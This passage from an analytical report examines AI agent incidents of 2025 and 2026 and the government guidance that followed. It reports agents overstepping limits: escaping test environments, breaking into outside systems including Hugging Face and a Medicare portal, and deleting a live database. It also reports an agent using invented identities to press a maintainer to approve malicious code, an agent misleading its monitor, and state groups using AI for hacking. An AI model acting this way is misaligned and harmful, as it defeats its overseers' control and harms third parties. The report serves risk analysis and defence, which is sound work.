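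Anthropic has since qualified parts of its account. It first described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Graham to testify, described the operation as "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description fits the evidence better than Anthropic's original one.

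Reports by other companies that autumn support the broader claim that state-linked hackers were using AI. The security company Volexity, which did publish indicators, concluded that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models. It based this partly on the group's "nonsensical decisions", so the AI's errors helped investigators detect its use. OpenAI reported attackers using its models to write basic prototypes of malicious software. Google said it had seen Russian military hackers using AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). None of these findings can confirm Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90%.

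### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone activists. Free software now provides much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build.

| Group | Who ran it | Targets | What it reached |
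|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | A suspected Chinese state group | About 30 organisations | A handful of them |
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data, a retailer's live systems and citizens' records |
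| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 political and related organisations | Internal access to at least 14 |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal actor | About 30 AI companies in four days, after an earlier break-in at one AI supplier | The supplier's keys to AI services, but not the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

One activist got into a third of the listed targets, built a search engine for exposing people connected to a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of data. In another case, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

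These cases don't show how often such attacks succeed, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found and sees only what people do with its own models. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that the new claims, like earlier ones, "cannot be verified". That complaint is weaker than it was in 2025, because this time Anthropic published indicators for several of the groups. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's account of how much of the work AI did.

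### How attackers cope with unreliable agents

Anthropic's account of the 2026 cyberattacks gives no figures for how often Claude invented findings, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk since GTG-1002. It also describes checks that operators built into their systems. GTG-50020's software retested each finding before adding it to a report, and GTG-10007 tested suspected flaws on its own copies of a product before relying on them.

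Break-ins are easy to check this way because a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. The research papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from agents were much harder to check because expert reviewers had to judge whether the ideas were good.

Suppose an attacker's agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in two, and falsely reports success in another 20. The attacker then has 22 claims to check. This would take less than two hours at five minutes per check, but more than four weeks if each check took a working day, in which case the false claims would be a serious obstacle. If the attacker can automate the checks, how often the agent is wrong hardly matters.

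Unreliability still limits how much attackers can leave to an agent. In the 2026 cases, people selected the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. But these limits did not prevent serious harm, because one person could supervise agents working on many targets at once.

People who produce propaganda may not consider false output a failure. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Most of the influence campaigns Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. Their main difficulty was finding an audience, which a more accurate model would not have solved.

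### Repeated attempts

An agent that nearly always fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the agent's success rate would not help defenders much, because the attacker could restore nearly the same odds by making 200 attempts.

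The safeguard is weakest where an attacker can easily try many times and needs to succeed only once. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access to AI services, so extra attempts cost almost nothing. Anthropic expects lower costs to encourage attacks on targets that were once not worth the effort. By contrast, few people would have the resources to fail 98 times at an attack that needs scarce materials or weeks of physical work.

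The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often not true. GTG-50020 used one method against all 30 AI companies with only slight changes. If such a method has a 2% chance of working, and works either on every target or on none, the attacker's chance of at least one success is still 2% after 100 attempts. A shared defence can also lower the attacker's chances, since a developer that bans the attacker's accounts stops all the remaining attempts at once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance and the ban came after the twentieth, the chance of at least one success would be about 33%, instead of 87% after all 100.

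Failures can also make later attempts more likely to succeed. When security products detected GTG-20006's malicious software, its agents revised the software until the products no longer detected it. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds than the calculation gives, unless the defenders learn faster.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they need a particular victim. Suppose one organisation in ten has a weakness that the agent can use, and each attempt against such an organisation succeeds 20% of the time. The average chance per attempt is again 2%. A criminal who tries 100 different organisations once each has the same 87% chance of getting into at least one. A spy who needs access to one particular ministry and makes all 100 attempts there has only about a 10% chance, because the ministry probably lacks the weakness.

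A spy loses more than a criminal does from being noticed. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that AI's speed and scale most help attackers who care more about "hacking everything" than about staying hidden. Agents' unreliability therefore protects better against a quiet operation, in which one clumsy attempt can alert the target, than against a criminal who will take any victim and can move on to the next.

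## What does a failed attempt say about future danger?

A failed attempt shows that an agent could not do something on one occasion, but it may also show a tendency to try. Tendency here means only how often a model does something under given conditions, not what it wants. The inability may not last. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, it grows about tenfold in a year, at least for work that a computer can check. An attempt that looked harmless in spring could then succeed by autumn, if the next models have the same tendency. Two analysts can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same case, depending on whether they give more weight to the failure or to the attempt.

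### Attempt, success and stopping

The chance that an agent does serious harm during a task is the product of three chances: that it attempts something harmful, that the attempt would succeed if nobody intervened, and that nobody stops it. Suppose an agent tries a forbidden route in 2% of its tasks, 5% of those attempts would succeed without intervention, and defenders miss one in five of the attempts that would succeed. The agent does harm in 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 of its tasks, or 2 in 10,000. If a new model tries the route just as often but half its attempts would succeed without intervention, the rate rises to 20 in 10,000.

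Before the new model arrived, an operator who counted failed attempts as well as harm would have had 200 warning events in 10,000 tasks, instead of 2.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the tendency to attempt something from the ability to do it. One model may try to stop a researcher from shutting it down without knowing which commands would work, while another may be able to block the shutdown but never try unless told to.

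The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a similar division for loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the connected systems are, what the agent can reach and what it has permission to do.

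The three chances can affect one another. A more capable agent may be better at both completing an attack and avoiding monitors. Broad access can also make up for a lack of skill, since an agent with a credential for a whole account can delete the account's data with one request.

| Evidence | Chance of an attempt | Chance it would succeed | Chance nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Shows that some people will give an agent a destructive goal | Close to nil with only web searches, notes and posts | Unknown, because nobody needed to stop it |
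| Time horizons | No evidence | Good evidence for similar tasks | No evidence |
| METR's 44 cases | Show what agents do on hard tasks, but give no rate | Some shortcuts worked | Monitoring could have caught them all, if applied |
| PocketOS deletion | One mistaken guess, so no rate | High once the agent had the token | Nothing blocked the request |
| GTG-1002 | People decided to attack | The group entered a handful of about 30 targets | Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after some break-ins |
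| AISI's 122 runs | A rate for one test | Unclear, because people intervened | A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt |
| Hugging Face attack | More than 90% of 533 established agents joined | The agents gained administrator-level access | Hugging Face took two days to lock them out |

How reassuring a failed attempt is depends on why it failed. In the most serious of AISI's cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer's refusal is therefore better evidence about one careful reviewer than about what the agent could do. ChaosGPT, by contrast, failed because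 it lacked the means to carry out its task.

### What 10 runs in 122 can support

AISI's 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) has a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. This interval accounts for chance variation in a small sample, but not for how the rate might change under different conditions. In these runs, AISI's agents had a hard hacking task, open internet access and no cyber classifiers.

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards this behaviour, though some agents did it even when they had the instructions they needed. A company whose agents file expense claims cannot apply the 8% to them. Their rate could be far lower, and AISI's test cannot be used to estimate it.

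Even within the test, the 8% is an average across very different models. AISI gave 43 of the runs to Mythos 5, 35 to GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 to the other five models combined. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions occurred in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
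| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 3–21%.

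AISI knows of no real-world harm from any of the ten runs, but ten is a small number from which to conclude that such attempts fail. If each run had independently had a 25% chance of causing harm, there would still have been about a 6% chance that none of them did.

### What 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out

Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no unsanctioned action. If the true rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but a rate near 0.3% remains possible. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 3,000 unsanctioned actions. Statisticians approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean runs, so the developer would need about three million clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a million.

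Testing can easily miss a real problem. Anthropic's July search found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At that rate, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would have a 96% chance of seeing no break-ins.

Developers can learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query will produce an unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability they observed rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extend the trend to a much larger set. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions, and worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

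Such a forecast is reliable only if real use resembles the test. That is less likely for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's later steps depend on the files, error messages and other agents it encounters.

### How METR judged risk without a rate

When nobody can calculate the three chances, analysts can still judge whether each is high enough to matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, does this for the agents that AI companies use internally. METR considered whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

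Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

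When assessing motive, METR considered real incidents and the incentives that the companies' training created, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misconduct. Under this approach, a failed attempt can be evidence of motive even if it shows that the agent lacked the means. METR counted agents' overreach on hard tasks as evidence of motive, though it knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

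On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had already caught many cases of harmful behaviour.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

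The Hugging Face attack two months later partly tested this judgement. The agents do not fully fit METR's definition because OpenAI launched them itself, but it had not permitted their message board or their attack. Hundreds of agents worked together for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing, and it then ended the tests. Both facts fit METR's conclusion, but METR said only "plausibly", so a summer without incidents would have fitted it too.

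METR also describes how its arrangements with the companies limited the report. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether others dropped out. The companies could redact or anonymise confidential information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it says its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

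METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report itself, though OpenAI did have that right over METR's later post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, companies are more likely to hide bad news than good news, so METR's finding that small deployments were plausible is easier to trust than its finding that robust ones were not feasible.

Other analysts grade individual incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its own scale for loss-of-control risk. Such grades help readers compare incidents on the same scale, but grades from different organisations are hard to compare. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no adequate basis, in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, for a common, clear and widely usable definition of loss of control.

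### Learning from near misses

Aviation offers a precedent for studying failures that hurt nobody. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for US pilots, controllers and others to report incidents like United's.

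The United crew's report would have been useful even without a failure rate, because the near miss and the crash had the same cause. AISI's most serious case could be useful in the same way. If the maintainer had approved the code, the steps the agent had already taken could have harmed people who used the software. Other projects can prepare for those steps without knowing how often agents take them. Selection bias in public catalogues matters less for this kind of preparation than for estimating risk.

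The main objection is that small failures need not share causes with large ones. At a refinery, measures that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent an explosion. BP treated falling rates of minor injuries at its US refineries as a sign that the refineries were safe, and then an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

The same could be true of agents. The deletion at PocketOS probably came from a wrong guess about what a command would affect. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a loss of control would require an agent to combine several abilities over a long period, including evading oversight and resisting attempts to regain control. An operator could therefore prevent every mistaken deletion without learning anything about the risk of losing control.

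A more capable agent is more likely to check which database it has opened before emptying it, but also more likely to succeed when it deliberately goes around a restriction. As agents improve, the number of incidents could therefore fall while the risk of a serious one rises.

Another view is that a large failure needs no special cause. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes the term in its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, ordinary faults will sometimes combine into a disaster. The Hugging Face attack partly fits, since it involved a shared server, tasks that may have been impossible and an alarm that did not lead staff to stop the run. Perrow's idea explains how the agents got out better than why so many of them joined an attack that many had described as out of scope.

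Analysts can judge how informative a near miss is by asking what would have had to change for it to cause serious harm. At AISI, a different decision by one maintainer might have been enough. ChaosGPT would have needed a far better model and access to something dangerous, so its failure is much less informative about how a disaster might happen.

### Anecdotes and human-like language

A year before AISI's incident, Summerfield and colleagues, also at AISI, warned researchers against reading too much into striking examples. They examined claims that AI models engage in "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. They compared the research behind these claims with earlier attempts to teach apes language.

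In the 1960s, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" from Nim was entirely repeated requests for an orange.

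Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in AI research. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as hacking, though these could simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They are less convinced that DeepSeek R1 often cheated, since its figure was 8%.

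Many experiments also gave the model a story in which wrongdoing was the obvious way to reach its goal, sometimes with an order to succeed "at all costs". A model that went along with the story may only have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues propose testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as it does over whether to finish a task or shut down, researchers have little reason to call its wavering over shutdown an attempt to survive.

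They also object to words such as "pretending", which imply that a model has beliefs and a stable identity. They argue that researchers need counts, control conditions and clearer theories to support claims of scheming, but they do not say that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

The evidence from 2026 meets some of these demands. Nobody invented a scenario to tempt the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose instructions limited them to a different method. AISI counted every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic used reruns with edited evidence to compare its models' behaviour under different conditions.

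The warning about language still applies. AISI writes that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, but says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An analyst can avoid this problem by describing what the agent did, which was to create false identities and use them to seek approval for malicious code. Users of the software would have suffered the same harm whatever the agent understood. The agent's beliefs matter more for predicting what it would do elsewhere.

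Some critics of AI hype still take the cases seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people "aren't wrong to be concerned" about the attack.

### Is ordinary security engineering enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that small failures foreshadow a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They use the term for an advanced AI system causing catastrophic harm by acting against the intent of its developer or user. They think the main defences lie outside the model, in established engineering practice.

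Some safeguards reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds or goes unstopped, so they can work even if nobody knows how to make attempts less likely. Examples include least privilege; fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state; and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Operators can also make actions reversible.

The cases support much of this argument. Proper isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins at real companies, and a token confined to the staging environment would have protected PocketOS's live data. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* takes a similar view and warns that exaggerated claims can obscure how AI is changing security threats. Recorded Future is a security company, so it has an interest in how customers respond to those threats.

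Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to drive most improvements in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with that view. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to contain its agents, yet testing continued after the June alarm. AISI, which has no product to sell, had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

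Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's way of testing was "totally normal" and had been for years. He thought the models had become capable enough for failures in testing to reach real systems. Ordinary security practice can therefore become inadequate as models improve, even if no one relaxes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it creates risks that even its developers do not foresee, and that this can justify banning the sale of dangerous products. They reply that restricting access to powerful models would gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. They would rather strengthen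 the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, though they accept that the transition will not be smooth by default.

That reply mainly concerns people who misuse AI. It is less convincing for agents that break rules unprompted inside the companies developing them, because restricting public access would not affect those agents.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, disputes the more basic claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The answer may depend on the kind of control. A network block or a missing credential works about equally well against a weak agent and a capable one, as long as neither can find a way around it. Malicious code, however, gets harder for a reviewer to recognise as agents get better at disguising it. The case for ordinary engineering is therefore strongest where operators can remove access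 altogether, and weaker where an agent needs broad access to do useful work.

### The position of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would allow it. Models that displayed such behaviour in laboratory tests typically failed in basic ways or got caught. The Report says it is unclear whether present misbehaviour is a sign of worse to come, and that there is too little evidence to tell how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale. It describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and says governments may need to prepare for it well in advance.

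Part of that assessment is now out of date. The Report said that agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles and that the most worrying behaviour had appeared only in basic forms in laboratories. By the end of July, agents had spent days working around obstacles and had broken into other companies' systems. The observation that such agents usually fail or get caught is still only partly right. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed before Anthropic told them.

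It is also unclear whether the tendency to break limits carries over from one generation of models to the next. GPT-6 Astra was worse at staying within limits than older OpenAI models in AISI's simulated network, but two newer models were better at it than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation. Because the simulations differed, neither result settles whether the tendency is growing or shrinking.

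## What security guidance have governments drawn from the cases?

Government guidance mostly tells operators to give agents less access, watch them more closely and be ready to stop them quickly. The main advice is in two documents from 2026. In May, six agencies from five countries advised organisations that build or use agents, and in October three US agencies advised the companies that train and test them. None of this advice is binding. It fits the year's failures well, but officials have rarely said which failures they had in mind.

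### Preparing for agents that find the gaps

NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA particularly has in mind unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

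Practice 1 covers technical controls. Operators should give each agent only the access its task needs and state the task's limits in its instructions. Where possible, they should use a new machine for each run and let agents communicate only through intended channels. Any network access should pass through a monitored gateway that blocks every destination not on a strict allowlist. The agencies also want operators to close off ways for an agent to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored, because an agent that did either might keep working after the operator had shut down the original.

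The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how to respond to particular events and have software enforce those decisions. Operators should then test the controls by trying to defeat them, using both people and AI systems. Because an AI tester is also an agent looking for a way past the controls, the agencies advise using one only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

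The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The general reason they give for going beyond ordinary security practice is that agents act on their own, behave differently from run to run and have advanced hacking abilities. Operators who run many agents cannot rely on a flaw being hard to find. If each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw in a server and 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1,200). With 10,000 agents, it is nearly certain. If agents can leave each other messages, as OpenAI's did, the one that finds the flaw can tell the others.

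Under Practice 2, which is about people, a company should define incidents and near misses, score their severity, run drills, give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour, and bring in independent auditors. Staff should assess the risks before a training run, test or deployment, which should go ahead only if senior leaders accept those risks. One assessment can cover several runs. The agencies have not yet produced their own severity scale, so companies may rate the same incident differently.

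### Detecting and stopping an agent

For practice 3, operators define each agent's boundary and monitor the model, the harness, the computer the agent runs on and the network. They should also plant canaries, which are decoys, such as fake credentials, that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. An agent on its assigned task has no reason to use a fake credential, so a single use is strong evidence of a problem.

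Practice 4 protects the monitors. Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs, and staff should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on whatever reads it. Many monitors are AI models, so text that misleads an agent can mislead them too. A monitor can also fail without an attack, as Anthropic's did when it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Network records are a useful check because the agent doesn't write them.

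Practice 5 covers the evidence a company should keep. National Law Review's list includes model weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, and logs that nobody can alter undetected, as far as an investigation needs them. It also includes records of actions that the harness rejected. Public catalogues have little information about safeguards that worked, and these records would add some.

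People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the family that caused the incident should cross-check them. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why this matters, since it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives of agents that included copies of Sol.

Under Practice 6, software should shut down the affected runs automatically, and the company should pause similar agents, cancel the credentials they reached and rebuild any compromised systems. The shutdown policy should also apply when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. In June, OpenAI staff saw an alert and advised that the run could continue. An automatic rule would not have left that decision to them, though it would also stop some expensive runs over false alarms.

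### Restarting and reporting

Under practice 7, a company rebuilds from verified versions of the model and software, fixes what the agent exploited, and checks that every control works before restarting. It should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. The replay is the most demanding test, because a new server can pass every routine check and still have the weakness that agents used on the old one.

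Restarting a training run is harder than restarting a test because the incident can shape the model. Training could reward the escape or, if the developer penalises only what the monitor caught, teach the model to hide it. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which avoids both outcomes. Going back to a version saved before the incident would help, but the developer would lose the training done since then.

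The last three practices concern reporting. Practice 8 is to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if it only passed through them on the way to its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. Practice 9 is to meet any legal reporting duties and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should list the systems the agent entered and explain its unsanctioned actions. Practice 10 is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

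### The six agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May, more than five months before the US practices came out in October. The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls it the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries. National Law Review is therefore wrong to describe the US practices as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

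The six agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | A customer-support agent relies on old permissions, and an attacker moves on to billing and refunds |
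| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, takes a shortcut, deceives people or obeys a malicious request | An agent that installs updates also deletes security logs because an insider asked it to |
| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents overload a system by passing around unclear tasks, then accept each other's false output |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents together produce a wrong result, and scattered logs hide which one was at fault |

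The governments' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process altogether. They advise organisations that adopt agents to start small, give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and be able to reverse its actions. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as deleting critical records.

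The rule about tasks is weaker than the rule about access. The job PocketOS gave its agent looked low risk, so an operator who judged the risk by the task alone would have missed the danger.

The six agencies also recommend having agents check each other's outputs. That may catch random errors, but agents built on the same model can make the same mistake, so the American advice to use a different model family is better. The six agencies also require a person's approval for high-stakes actions.

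The May guidance is for a company that can keep its office agent away from sensitive work. The October practices are for a developer that has to give a model a dangerous task to find out how well it can hack, so they cover containment, evidence and restarting in more detail. The May guidance is more useful against prompt injection, which it treats as a central threat and proposes to counter with filters and checks on what agents read.

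Singapore's framework adds more about the people who use agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and enable end users to act responsibly. The last recommendation applies to the case of the reviewer who chose "Allow Always" for Meta's Muse without expecting it to sell his keyboard. Better information about that permission might have helped him more than any control on a training run.

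Japan's AI Safety Institute has also produced a guide to incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) lists it among the existing resources for a NIST workshop.

### Matching the practices to the failures

The table applies the October practices to failures in the public record. The agencies did not make these matches themselves.

| Practice | Failure | How it could have helped | What it would not solve |
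|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (1) | PocketOS's deleted database | A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted live data | Some agents need permission to delete |
| Network allowlist (1) | Anthropic's tests that reached the internet | It would have blocked unlisted addresses, whatever the model believed | Staff who wrongly think a machine is offline may not set one up |
| Limits on communication between agents (1) | The message board on OpenAI's package server | Separate servers would have kept agents from reading each other's notes | A single agent can still find a way out |
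| A clear task scope (1) | Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company with its target's name | A list of permitted systems might have ruled the company out | GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond a narrower scope |
| Automatic shutdown (6) | OpenAI's June alert | The run would have stopped without a decision by staff | The monitor has to notice the problem first |
| Verified containment (7) | OpenAI's test, restarted in July on a fresh server | A replay could have shown that agents could still build a message board | A replay covers only known methods |
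| Notice to affected parties (8) | The Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI could have written soon after it recorded the access in August | OpenAI first had to find the access in its logs |

Least privilege and the allowlist are the measures most likely to have prevented the harm. PocketOS, however, was using an agent in its business, not training or testing one. The October practices "may also apply" to such companies, but the May guidance addresses them directly.

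The OpenAI restart most closely matches practice 7, because replacing the server and blocking the known flaw did not stop agents from starting a new message board.

### Cited incidents and inferred ones

NIST, NSA and CISA name no company or incident in the introduction, definitions or first practice of the October document. NSA (2026) lists three kinds of control incident in its press release (unsanctioned network activity, removal of data and compromise of systems), also without naming a case. According to The Vanguard USA, the news site CyberScoop explicitly linked the guidance to the cases, noting that it followed a summer in which several companies said their models had escaped test environments.

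According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presents the practices as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and says they draw on existing standards and its own experience of testing advanced models. The project therefore began a year before the Hugging Face attack, but its details may still reflect that attack. Preventing "unauthorized coordination" between agents is an unusual thing to ask for, and it closely fits what happened at OpenAI. A connection is a reasonable inference, though only the agencies could confirm it.

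The six agencies published the May guidance before the summer's break-ins, so it could not have drawn on them. It came out a week after the PocketOS deletion, which left the agencies little time to take account of that case. They refer to real research in general terms, for example when they write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, but all five of their scenarios are hypothetical.

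### Victims, prompt injection and enforcement

The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the October document addresses developers but not their victims. By his account, about half of the roughly 30 cases that companies disclosed reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. Practice 8 entitles these organisations to a notice, but the document doesn't advise them on what to do when they receive one.

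Practice 6 covers only the credentials under the developer's control, so victims have to cancel their own credentials. They also have to keep their logs long enough to investigate. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. Services Australia's staff were still checking the server's logs on 18 September. If the agency had followed the 90-day schedule, it would have lost its records of the Medicare access on about 17 September.

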